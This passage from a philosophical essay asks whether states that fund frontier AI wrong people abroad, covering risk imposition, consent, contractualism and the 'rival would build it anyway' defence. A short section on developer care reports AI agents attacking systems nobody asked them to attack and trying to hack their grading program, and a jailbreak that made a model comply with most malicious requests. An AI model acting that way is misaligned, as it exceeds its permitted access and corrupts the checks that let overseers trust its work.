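The answer is less clear if the plant would save 5,000 citizens. A utilitarian would build it. Miller, who balances partiality against human rights, might allow it with generous compensation. But saving 5,000 lives while losing 100 is a reason anyone could give, whatever their nationality. Someone who treated bodily safety as an absolute right would still refuse.

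It also matters whether the neighbours share in the gain. If the plant's electricity let them close coal stations that would have killed 300 of them, with the risk spread evenly across the population, the plant would make each neighbour safer, and few people would call that harm. Paying them is a less complete answer. At $10 million a life, a one in 100,000 risk is worth $100, so the government could pay every neighbour $100 and leave its own citizens $9 billion better off. That might satisfy a utilitarian who cared about fairness. But a citizen who loses out from a dam can vote against the government and may gain from the next project, while a neighbour who is paid $100 has no vote there and no later project to gain from. People abroad may also gain from AI, and a new drug could make some of them safer, but higher tax payments by the developer would not help them.

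A follower of Hobbes could reject all of this, because Hobbes thought there was neither justice nor injustice between sovereigns. On that view a government may build the plant whatever harm it does next door, but it has no moral complaint if the neighbours build a worse one upwind. Few governments accept that when they are downwind, as the United States showed in the Trail smelter dispute. Vernon (2010), in *A global harm principle?*, works out duties to outsiders by generalising from what citizens owe each other. By similar reasoning, citizens who expect protection from a neighbour's plant have to grant the neighbours the same protection.

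Whether the plant is justified also depends on the size of the risk. If each neighbour faced a one in 100 risk of death, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, and neither partiality nor a $10 billion saving could justify the plant. At one in ten million, the expected toll would be one death. Most people would allow that risk, which is similar to the danger countries impose on each other with aircraft and lorries. Between those figures, whether the plant would breach the duty not to harm depends on whether a risk counts as a harm before anybody is hurt.

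A one in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill all 10 million neighbours has the same expected toll as the original plant, 100 deaths, but the explosion would destroy a whole country. Miller's reason for partiality counts against taking that chance. If a national community is valuable enough to justify favouring its members, the neighbours' community is valuable too, and a government that cares about its own nation's survival has a reason to care about theirs.

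## Exposing people abroad to risk without their consent

*Risk imposition* means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A state that funds frontier AI may be imposing a risk on people in every other country, though most likely none of them will be hurt. If exposure alone wrongs nobody, they have no moral complaint unless a catastrophe happens, and by then many of them may be dead.

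### When the gun doesn't fire

Suppose someone loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that it would be permissible for a bystander to stop this by force and for the state to punish it, and that no amount of pleasure gained from it would justify it. These are the usual signs that an act violates someone's rights, and they are present here even though the stranger was neither hurt nor frightened.

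Philosophers disagree about what people lose when they are exposed to risk. Oberdiek argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that exposure to risk can reduce a person's autonomy, because people need a range of safe options from which to plan their lives. Someone who lays a trap on a path near your house takes away a safe option, even if you stay at home that day. Oberdiek concedes that not every risk reduces autonomy, since a trap in a remote forest does not affect someone who lives in a city.

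A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, objects that once the danger has passed, the stranger's options are the same as before. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, adds a case in which the attacker loads the gun with a blank, mistaking it for a live round. The victim was never in danger, but the attacker still wronged him. Rowe concludes that imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them.

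Rowe's view seems right, and it limits what people abroad could claim after a careless AI project that happened to end well. They could say that the funding state had wronged them and demand that it take more care next time. But they would have a weak claim to compensation, since courts usually award it only for harm.

### How small a risk people must accept

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. In Smith's example, making toast has perhaps a one in several billion chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and nobody thinks the neighbour has a right to forbid it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation.

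Nozick considered limiting the risks people may impose on others by expected harm, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so that people could impose only very small chances of very bad outcomes. He could not find a justification for a limit high enough to allow most ordinary activity. People who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If imposing an expected harm worth a penny did too, most ordinary activity would be forbidden.

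A limit based on probability alone has other problems. Suppose people may impose a risk of death below one in 500,000. Someone could then pick a six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, one of which holds a single bullet, and fire it at a stranger. The risk of death would be one in 600,000, but firing would still be plainly wrong. Smith also discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in one of two places. Dumping it in a pond shared with one neighbour would expose that neighbour to a one in 1,000 risk, and dumping it in a river would expose each of a million people downstream to a one in a million risk. A limit between those figures would permit only the river, where the chance of harming at least one person is about 63 percent. A government that judged an AI project only by the risk to each person abroad would likewise overlook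 the chance of harming at least one of them.

Smith's solution is to consider whether a harm would be abnormal as well as whether it is probable. If a toaster burns down a house, people look for a fault that explains it. If someone picks a gun with one loaded chamber from a pile of empty ones and it goes off, nothing needs explaining, however large the pile. This distinction separates making toast from playing Russian roulette, but how it applies to AI depends on disputed facts. Building a model would be more like making toast if a catastrophe could happen only after several safeguards had failed in unusual ways, and closer to firing the gun if ordinary training sometimes produces dangerous models and nobody can tell which ones.

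According to Nozick, a society can forbid a risky act, permit it if the risk-taker pays anyone who is hurt, or permit it if the risk-taker pays everyone exposed. He suspected that nothing can compensate a person for death, and suggested that paying everyone exposed might be the next best thing. He also worried about people who take risks they could never pay for, and asked why some should "have to bear the costs of others' freedom". That worry applies to every state that funds frontier AI, because none could pay for a global catastrophe.

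### The expected-deaths sum

A utilitarian would usually compare a project's expected losses with its expected gains, and does not need a limit on risk. An AI project with a 0.1 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity would cause an expected 820,000 deaths, about 787,000 of them outside the United States. If one funder accounts for 0.4 percent of the risk, its share of the expected deaths abroad is about 3,150.

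The result changes enormously with the inputs:

| Chance of the event | Share of humanity killed | Funder's share of the risk | Expected deaths abroad | Funder's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.4% | 787,000 | 3,150 |
| One in a million | 10% | 0.4% | 787 | 3 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 7.9 million | 31,500 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.4% | 7.9 million | 31,500 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 787,000 | 78,700 |

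A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill 3.15 million people amounts to 3,150 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, that is an expected loss of $31.5 billion, more than 150 times the $200 million ceiling on one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts. At one chance in a million, the expected loss is only about $31.5 million. If the contract's benefits are worth about $200 million, the expected loss outweighs them once the chance of disaster exceeds roughly one in 157,000. Two officials who agreed about everything except the probability could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the contract.

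They would also have to allow for mistakes in the estimate. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) argues that for people who rely on experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the panel has misunderstood the problem and the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in 91,000, which is eleven times the panel's estimate and high enough for them to reject the contract.

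The funder's 0.4 percent is the least reliable input because it is the Pentagon contract's share of OpenAI's annualised revenue, not its share of the risk. The contract might pay for safety tests, or for the one experiment that causes a catastrophe. Shares of risk also need not add up to 100 percent. If a project cannot go ahead without both of its funders, either could remove the whole risk by refusing to pay. And if the 0.1 percent is the risk from the whole AI industry, 0.4 percent of one company's revenue is an even less reliable measure of the funder's share of that risk.

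Even with perfect inputs, the sum would leave out how the risk is distributed. Sven Ove Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death with exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each. Minimising expected deaths means choosing the first option, because 0.9 is less than 1, although many people would think it fairer to spread the danger. The method also gives no extra weight to avoiding large disasters. It ranks a one in 100,000 chance that fifty people die as better than a one in 1,000 chance that one person dies. A utilitarian can partly answer this by counting the further damage a large disaster does. A world that had lost 820 million people at once might also lose the hospitals and food supplies that kept many of the survivors alive.

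The sum also gives the same result whether or not the people exposed have agreed to the risk.

The figures above also leave out future people. By those figures, extinction is ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity, but only the smaller disaster leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild. People who think it matters whether humanity has a future will consider extinction far more than ten times as bad. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. One common reason for this view is that a major policy changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, so it leaves no particular distant person better or worse off. Even if that is right, it would not justify leaving out a child born next year whom an AI model kills at the age of ten.

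### A fair exchange of risks

An American's chance of dying on the road in a year is about one in 9,000. The AI project in the example exposes each person to a similar risk, one in 10,000, so a defender could ask why people accept the risk from traffic but not from the project.

One answer is that most people who face danger from traffic also use the roads. Nozick discusses a proposal by the American legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to a "risk pool" in which each may impose normal risks on the others and must accept the same in return. Nozick pointed out that this is unfair to a child killed by a car before being old enough to drive.

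*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson 2003) generalizes the idea of exchange into a rule under which everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but this right is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The exchange can involve different kinds of risk and benefit. For example, someone who never drives is exposed to risk from traffic but gains from ambulances and food deliveries.

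Frontier AI does not fit this rule well. An American laboratory may endanger people in Kenya, but no Kenyan laboratory is building frontier models that endanger Americans. The US government could reply that all countries also expose one another to other risks, such as diseases from their farms and the effects of their carbon emissions. That is a fair point, but it does not help the United States much, because the exchange of risks was already unequal before AI. The average American emits many times as much carbon dioxide as the average Kenyan.

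The United States and China come closer to a fair exchange of risks, because each has developers that could endanger the other's people. But the exchange must also benefit the people exposed, and a race could leave both countries in more danger than if neither had hurried. An agreement between the two also could not justify the risk to everyone else.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A motorist has all three roles. American officials and executives decide on a Pentagon AI contract, benefit from it and bear some of the risk. A farmer in rural Kenya who has never used a chatbot also bears the risk, but has no part in the decision and has so far received little or no benefit.

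### Small risks to many people

*Contractualism*, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is wrong if it is permitted only by principles that someone could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's and do not add complaints together. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache. This seems to protect people abroad, since even many small gains at home could not justify killing one of them. But contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint someone has when they face only a small chance of death.

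*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes a test case proposed by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. Frick chooses the second because it offers every child better prospects beforehand, or *ex ante*. A parent with one sick child would make the same choice. Contractualists who judge by the expected result, or *ex post*, choose the first. They reason that some child will die if everyone gets the second, and that this child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

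Frick's approach could support a strong argument for funding AI. If the project exposes each person to a one in 10,000 risk of death but improves their chance of surviving disease by more than that, everyone's prospects improve. The improvement would not have to be large, because roughly 60 million people die each year. AI that prevented 1.4 percent of one year's deaths would save about as many lives as the project would be expected to take. Funding the project on these grounds would also treat foreigners as equals, provided they shared in the improvement.

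But this argument compares the risky project with no project at all. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. If careful testing would halve the danger and delay the cures by only a few months, people abroad could reject the untested version and still want the cures. The argument therefore supports funding AI with strict safety conditions much more strongly than funding it without them.

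Rüger gives a reason to doubt Frick's approach altogether. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box with ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their thick glass will stop the bullets but splinter and permanently disfigure the hostages. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, every hostage has better prospects when the villain shoots at the weak box, because a one in 26 chance of death is better than near-certain disfigurement on Rüger's scale of well-being. Under Frick's approach, you should then let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why hiding the victim's identity should make that acceptable. Governments do not know who would die in an AI catastrophe either,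 and their ignorance should not make those deaths easier to justify.

The AI example also exposes a weakness that both kinds of contractualism share. Some deaths are practically certain in the vaccine case, but in the AI example there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody dies. Endörfer suggests that when it is not foreseeable that anyone will be harmed, even ex post contractualists might discount a complaint by its probability. Each person would then have only a small complaint, no stronger than if the project threatened that person alone. Most people would think it matters a great deal that the project also threatens hundreds of millions of others. The expected-deaths sum reflects this, and contractualists need some way to account for it.

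### Cures and cheaper services as payment

AI could benefit the world on average while hundreds of millions of people receive only the risk, so a funding state that points to the new medicines, faster growth and cheaper services it expects from AI may not be compensating everyone it exposes. Some of these benefits cross borders easily. A malaria vaccine found with AI's help could save children whose parents have never been online. But about two billion people still have no internet connection and gain little from a cheaper chatbot. Growth is likely to favour the owners of AI companies and the governments that tax them, while workers abroad whose jobs AI takes over may become poorer.

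Even if the benefits were large, people abroad might object that nobody had asked them. A doctor may not give a healthy adult a drug with a small risk of death just because the drug would probably do them good. Nozick's distinction between full and market compensation shows part of what people lose when nobody asks them. *Full compensation* leaves a person no worse off than before, while *market compensation* is what they would have received by negotiating first. Suppose a company would pay up to $5,000 for permission to expose a neighbour to a risk, and the neighbour would accept $1,000. They might negotiate a price of $3,000. If the company goes ahead without asking and pays $1,000 afterwards, it keeps the whole $4,000 gain. Similarly, a state that offers just enough benefit to offset the risk takes everything that people abroad could have gained by bargaining.

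A promised benefit is also worth less if nothing guarantees it. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV survivable in rich countries, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. Few of the Africans who needed the drugs received them until cheap generic versions and foreign aid arrived in the 2000s. A medicine developed with AI could reach poor countries just as late, and a funding state could cut off access to AI services by changing its export rules. The defence would be much stronger if the state had bound itself in advance, for instance by requiring companies that use publicly funded AI to license any resulting medicines to poor countries at cost.

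It also matters when compensation is paid. Endörfer imagines an Amish farmer, Jeb, who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. Everyone under the flight path had a one in a million chance of such an injury, and $500,000 would make up for it. The airlines could pay each of them 50 cents beforehand or pay $500,000 to anyone who is hit. The two schemes have the same expected value, but it would be callous to tell Jeb that he had already had his 50 cents. Cheaper AI services are like the 50 cents, because they give many people a little and the victims nothing extra. After an AI catastrophe, however, no state could afford to compensate the victims in full. Paying everyone beforehand would hardly be easier. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,000, and paying that to everyone outside the United States would cost about $7.9 trillion.

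### Consent and the all-affected principle

If everyone abroad agreed to the risk, the complaint would largely disappear. But the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that requiring everyone's consent gives each person a veto. Under such a rule, one resident could stop all the traffic in a town, and among 8.2 billion people somebody would certainly refuse any AI project.

Some philosophers rely on *hypothetical consent* instead and ask what people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that such a person would have an equal chance of being anyone, which means a 96 percent chance of living outside the United States. This person would weigh everyone's expected gains and losses equally, much as a utilitarian would. The philosopher John Rawls assumed that the person would have no probabilities to go on and would make the worst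 position as good as possible. This could be a reason to reject AI, or a reason to develop it if the worst position is that of a child who dies of a disease AI would have cured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that the exercise helps with real risks, which are very different from not knowing who one is. People abroad could also object that nobody asked for their actual consent.

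The *all-affected principle* requires less than consent. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and it has roots in a Roman legal maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. Warren (2017) explains in *The All-Affected Interests Principle* that the idea is appealing because people who have no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they can barely control.

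In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin used the principle to ask who should belong to an electorate. A vote cannot settle that, because someone would first have to decide who could take part. A state also cannot give votes only to the people its decision actually affects, because nobody knows who they are until the decision is made. If voters reject a dam, for example, the people whose farms it would have flooded keep their land. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which, taken literally, gives almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

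Many critics consider it absurd to give everyone affected by a decision a say in it. An American interest rate can affect jobs in Brazil, but few people think Brazilians should help elect Congress. One response, which Angell and Huseby consider in *The All Affected Principle* (2020), is to give more weight to people with more at stake. Brazilians would then have very little influence over American school budgets, but as much as Americans over a project that could kill everyone. The objection is therefore weakest for catastrophic risk. Even so, giving everyone a say would not guarantee safety, because a majority of the world's people might vote to accept the risk for the medicines the project could produce.

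Under a rival view, the *all-subjected principle*, only people who have to obey a law should vote on it. That would exclude Kenyans from decisions about American AI contracts, since American procurement law does not bind them. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious problems with even the best version of this principle, and argue that the all-affected principle has to supplement it.

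A government can apply the all-affected principle without holding a worldwide vote. The weakest form is consultation, in which the government publishes its risk assessment before funding a project, invites objections from abroad and answers them with reasons. International law already requires consultation in some cases. Consultation might reveal dangers that officials had missed, such as one country's hospitals all depending on the same vulnerable computer system, but it would not oblige the government to change its plans. A stronger form would give foreign representatives seats on a safety board with the power to delay a training run. This would limit foreign influence to the part of the decision that endangers people abroad, without giving every person on Earth a veto.

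### Whether governments can consent for their peoples

In practice, people abroad would usually give or refuse consent through their governments. Governments already accept risks for their citizens, as when they let foreign airliners fly over their towns, and international law generally treats a state's valid consent as a defence for the state that relied on it. The moral case for letting governments consent for their citizens is fairly good when voters can remove the government and officials understand the danger and can refuse without being punished. A government can also bargain for safety tests or access to medicines, which an individual could not do.

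Consent is much harder to defend when it comes from a dictator who signs away the safety of people who cannot remove him. The problem resembles Pogge's example of a general who seizes power and borrows money in the country's name. A poor democracy might also not be free to refuse if the funding state threatened to cut off the cloud services its hospitals depend on.

No government has given this kind of consent to frontier AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, many governments recognised the danger, but that does not mean they accepted it. A country that buys AI services has not accepted the risk either, just as someone who buys electricity has not agreed to live next to an unsafe reactor.

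Consent also works badly for dangers that nobody can confine to one place. If Kenya accepted the risk from an American project in return for medicines, it could consent only for Kenyans. People in Tanzania would face the same danger, perhaps without the medicines, and their government could not protect them by refusing. Withdrawing consent would not help Kenya once a developer had published a dangerous model's weights. Even if a hundred governments signed such a deal, people in the remaining countries would face the same risk.

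## The defence that a rival would build it anyway

A funding state might admit that people abroad never agreed to the risk, but argue that refusing to fund AI would not protect them, because a rival would build the same systems with less care. American officials and AI companies who make this argument usually have China in mind. If they are right, American funding makes a farmer in Kenya safer, and the objection about consent is much weaker.

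### The argument and its missing step

The defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival will build the most capable AI systems whether or not the funding state supports any.
2. The rival will take less care.
3. So a state that funds a more careful developer lowers the risk to everyone, including people abroad.

Politicians tend to stop after the first premise. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that China was mobilising "vast national resources" to catch up, and that America should keep as large a lead as possible. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined him. Two days later, Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). That gives Americans a reason to want the lead, but it gives Kenyans one only if an American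 lead makes them safer too.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a fuller version of the defence. It argues that democracies should set the rules for AI, that Chinese laboratories do less safety testing, and that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models too early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he rejects the crudest form of the defence. In a second essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he denied that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says the aim is to set an example that market pressure then spreads to other companies. Mowshowitz objects that a company that races in order to set an example also gives its competitors a reason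 to race.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the rival's project has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful developer's has a 1 percent chance. If the careful project replaces the rival's, the risk falls to 1 percent. If both go ahead and the dangers are independent, the risk rises to about 3 percent. The careful developer would then have to cut the rival's risk roughly in half to leave the world no worse off than with the rival's project alone.

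The defence therefore needs another premise, that the funded project stops the rival's, slows it or makes it safer. A developer in the lead could do this by helping defenders first, as Anthropic did when it gave selected partners early access to a model that finds software flaws. With that model's help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer American lead would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Those benefits depend on developers using the time for safety and the government negotiating.

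### How close the rival is

Chinese developers are close behind American ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes an American lead over China of about seven months. All these figures compare released models, and the gap between unreleased models could be wider. Still, a Chinese developer would probably match today's public American models within a year even if American companies stopped work tomorrow.

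It is less clear that China could build much more capable systems at the same pace. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

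Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, but that they are close behind American ones partly because of gaps in export controls and *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. If that is right, some of China's progress depends on America's. An American company that releases a better model gives its Chinese competitors a better one to copy, so a government that funds the leader may also be helping the follower. The first premise would then be only partly true, because without that help the rival would still build such systems, but later, and nobody has a good estimate of how much later.

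Funding may also speed up the rival by alarming its government. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China as well as to slow down, and China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, as saying that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security. A Chinese official could easily take Pentagon contracts as a reason to spend more. But Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the American export controls began, so American funding probably affects how fast China moves more than whether it competes.

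Many of an American developer's closest rivals are also American. A company can truthfully say that a domestic competitor would build the same model anyway, because the company cannot stop it. The US government can regulate both, so it can use this defence only when the rival developer is abroad.

### Whether the funded developer is more careful

Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When a US government testing centre used a common trick to get round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic and the US government both compete with these laboratories, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

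These results mostly concern misuse. They are much weaker evidence about whether a developer can keep control of its own systems, and the American record on that is not reassuring. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Similar but less serious incidents occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

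For the defence to work, the government must also choose developers for their care. The Pentagon instead put speed first in January 2026, when the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy in which the Department of War (2026) accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth ordered officials to make the newest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to treat a supplier's ability to do this as a primary criterion in buying AI. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It mostly concerns how the armed forces use AI, not how companies train it, but it gives suppliers little reason to spend an extra two months testing a model.

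A national security memorandum from Trump offers some evidence on the other side. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it requires contracts to include terms on reliability and control, and the government does its own testing. If officials enforce those terms, American funding will make developers somewhat more careful. But the terms cover the systems the government buys, and people in other countries would also want to know about the experiments a developer runs on models it has not yet sold.

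### What a six-week delay achieves

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model while its competitors carried on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had postponed pretraining, the first major stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

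Anthropic postponed one stage of training but continued its other research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably understates the delay slightly.

Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of these waits using the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. During each wait, researchers would keep working with the previous AI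 model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures would provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

The estimate of two to three days supports a modest version of the rival defence, since it suggests that one company can't slow the field much by postponing one training run. But the figure is small because only one company held back, and only on part of its work, so it is weak evidence about larger acts of restraint. A country that stopped all frontier development would gain more time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, thought an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they would probably have a couple of years before someone else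 caught up. These are rough judgements, but the time gained grows with the number of countries that take part, because each new member removes a rival who could catch up.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

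### Harm that would happen anyway

A weaker form of the defence claims only that the funding makes no difference. Suppose two factories each release enough waste into a river on the same night to kill all 1,000 people in a town downstream. Each owner can truthfully say that the townspeople would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither owner would have done wrong, even though the waste killed 1,000 people.

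The British philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Both owners acted wrongly because the town would have lived if both had held back. The same reasoning applies to two states that each fund a dangerous AI project and point to the other as their excuse. It applies less clearly to a small investor in one of the projects, whom others would quickly replace.

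Shelly Kagan, an American philosopher, asks in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) what people can expect from their acts when they don't know whether those acts will make a difference. If there is a 10 percent chance that the other factory's pump will fail that night, an owner who dumps waste has a 10 percent chance of killing 1,000 people, or 100 expected deaths. If the AI project has a 0.1 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and there is one chance in 20 that the rival would stop if the funding state did, stopping would save an expected 41,000 lives. A defender would have to weigh this against the danger of leaving the work to a less careful rival in the other 19 cases. That comparison might favour the defender, who would need evidence to show that it does.

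The American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong is more sympathetic to people whose contributions are tiny. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he found no convincing principle that makes it wrong to take a car that uses a lot of petrol for a Sunday drive, since global warming will happen with or without that drive. He argued that the driver's real duty is to press governments to act. This does little to excuse a state that funds AI, because the state is itself a government and can regulate and negotiate in ways a driver cannot. International law also offers the defence little support, since the International Court of Justice held in the Bosnian case that a state must make an effort even if it would have failed alone.

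A funder also cannot defend itself by claiming both that its money makes little difference and that it makes the developer safer. If OpenAI would build the same models without the Pentagon's $200 million, the contract adds little to the danger, but it can't be making OpenAI safer either. If the money pays for safety tests that OpenAI would otherwise skip, it does make a difference, and the government is responsible for the money's other effects too.

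### A country on neither side

Kenya has no frontier developer to protect. Kenyans face the combined risk from American and Chinese laboratories, and one side pulling ahead makes them safer only if it lowers that total. Anthropic argues that Chinese surveillance technology has helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent, and a Kenyan who feared this might still hope that America wins. That hope would not mean accepting a danger from American laboratories that better precautions could remove.

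*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) criticises Amodei's earlier proposal that democracies coordinate their AI rules among themselves and keep chips from their adversaries. A biological weapon designed with a model's help would threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Developing countries are among the most exposed, yet Ryan finds that the proposal mentions them only as recipients of benefits.

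Kenya could reasonably accept the rival defence on three conditions. First, there should be evidence that the funded developer is more careful than the rival. Second, this comparison should come from someone neither side employs and cover laboratory accidents as well as misuse. Third, the funding state should be able to show that it chooses developers for their greater care and would stop funding one that fell short.

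Kenya would also need a way to check whose developers are careful. The American and Chinese governments can each say that their own are the careful ones, and at least one of them must be wrong. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access its employees have. This is a real step, but it covers one company, and an evaluator's report helps Kenya only if the Kenyan government receives the findings. Ryan would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Inspection is hard to negotiate, which Ryan takes as a reason to start early. In 2001, for example, the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

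The remaining condition is a standing offer to stop if the rival stops too, on terms that each side can verify. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that shows what those terms might be. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 model used, and have inspectors monitor large collections of AI chips. Finke recommends that a limit of this kind last for a fixed period and then be replaced by conditions for safe development, which a new organisation would set. Kenya might want a say in that organisation, since the draft agreement initially gives seats on its governing council only to the United States and China.

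A state that believes this defence has little reason not to offer its rival a verified joint halt. If the rival refuses, the state can carry on as before, and if the rival accepts, the danger that supposedly justified the funding goes away. Scher and colleagues acknowledge real drawbacks, including the loss of America's lead, forgone benefits and secrets that inspectors might expose, but most of these arise only if the rival accepts. A government that would rather keep its lead than accept such a halt is no longer arguing that it builds AI only because its rival will.

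Supporters of the defence disagree about timing. Anthropic thinks talks with China on safety will go best once America has a large lead, and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Lifland would have the United States pause first to show that it is serious, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Kenya could fairly ask how large a lead the United States would need before starting talks, since no lead may ever seem big enough.

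American policy did not meet these conditions in late 2026. There was real but incomplete evidence of greater care, outside inspection depended largely on the companies' consent, and Trump had rejected even a slowdown. China had not met the conditions either, and its laboratories published less. If the United States made a verifiable offer and China rejected it, most of Kenya's complaint about the race would then be against China, though Kenya could still object to any American project that skipped feasible precautions.

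## What a funding government owes other countries

A government can start taking precautions before it pays anyone. In its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, the International Law Commission said that when someone wants to carry out a dangerous activity on a state's territory, the state should assess the risk, tell the countries exposed to it, consult them and warn them if something goes wrong. The articles are not a treaty, and they address the state that authorises the activity, which may not be the one that funds it. But a funding state can take the same steps, and it has most influence over a developer in the weeks before it signs the contract.

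### Assessing the danger before paying

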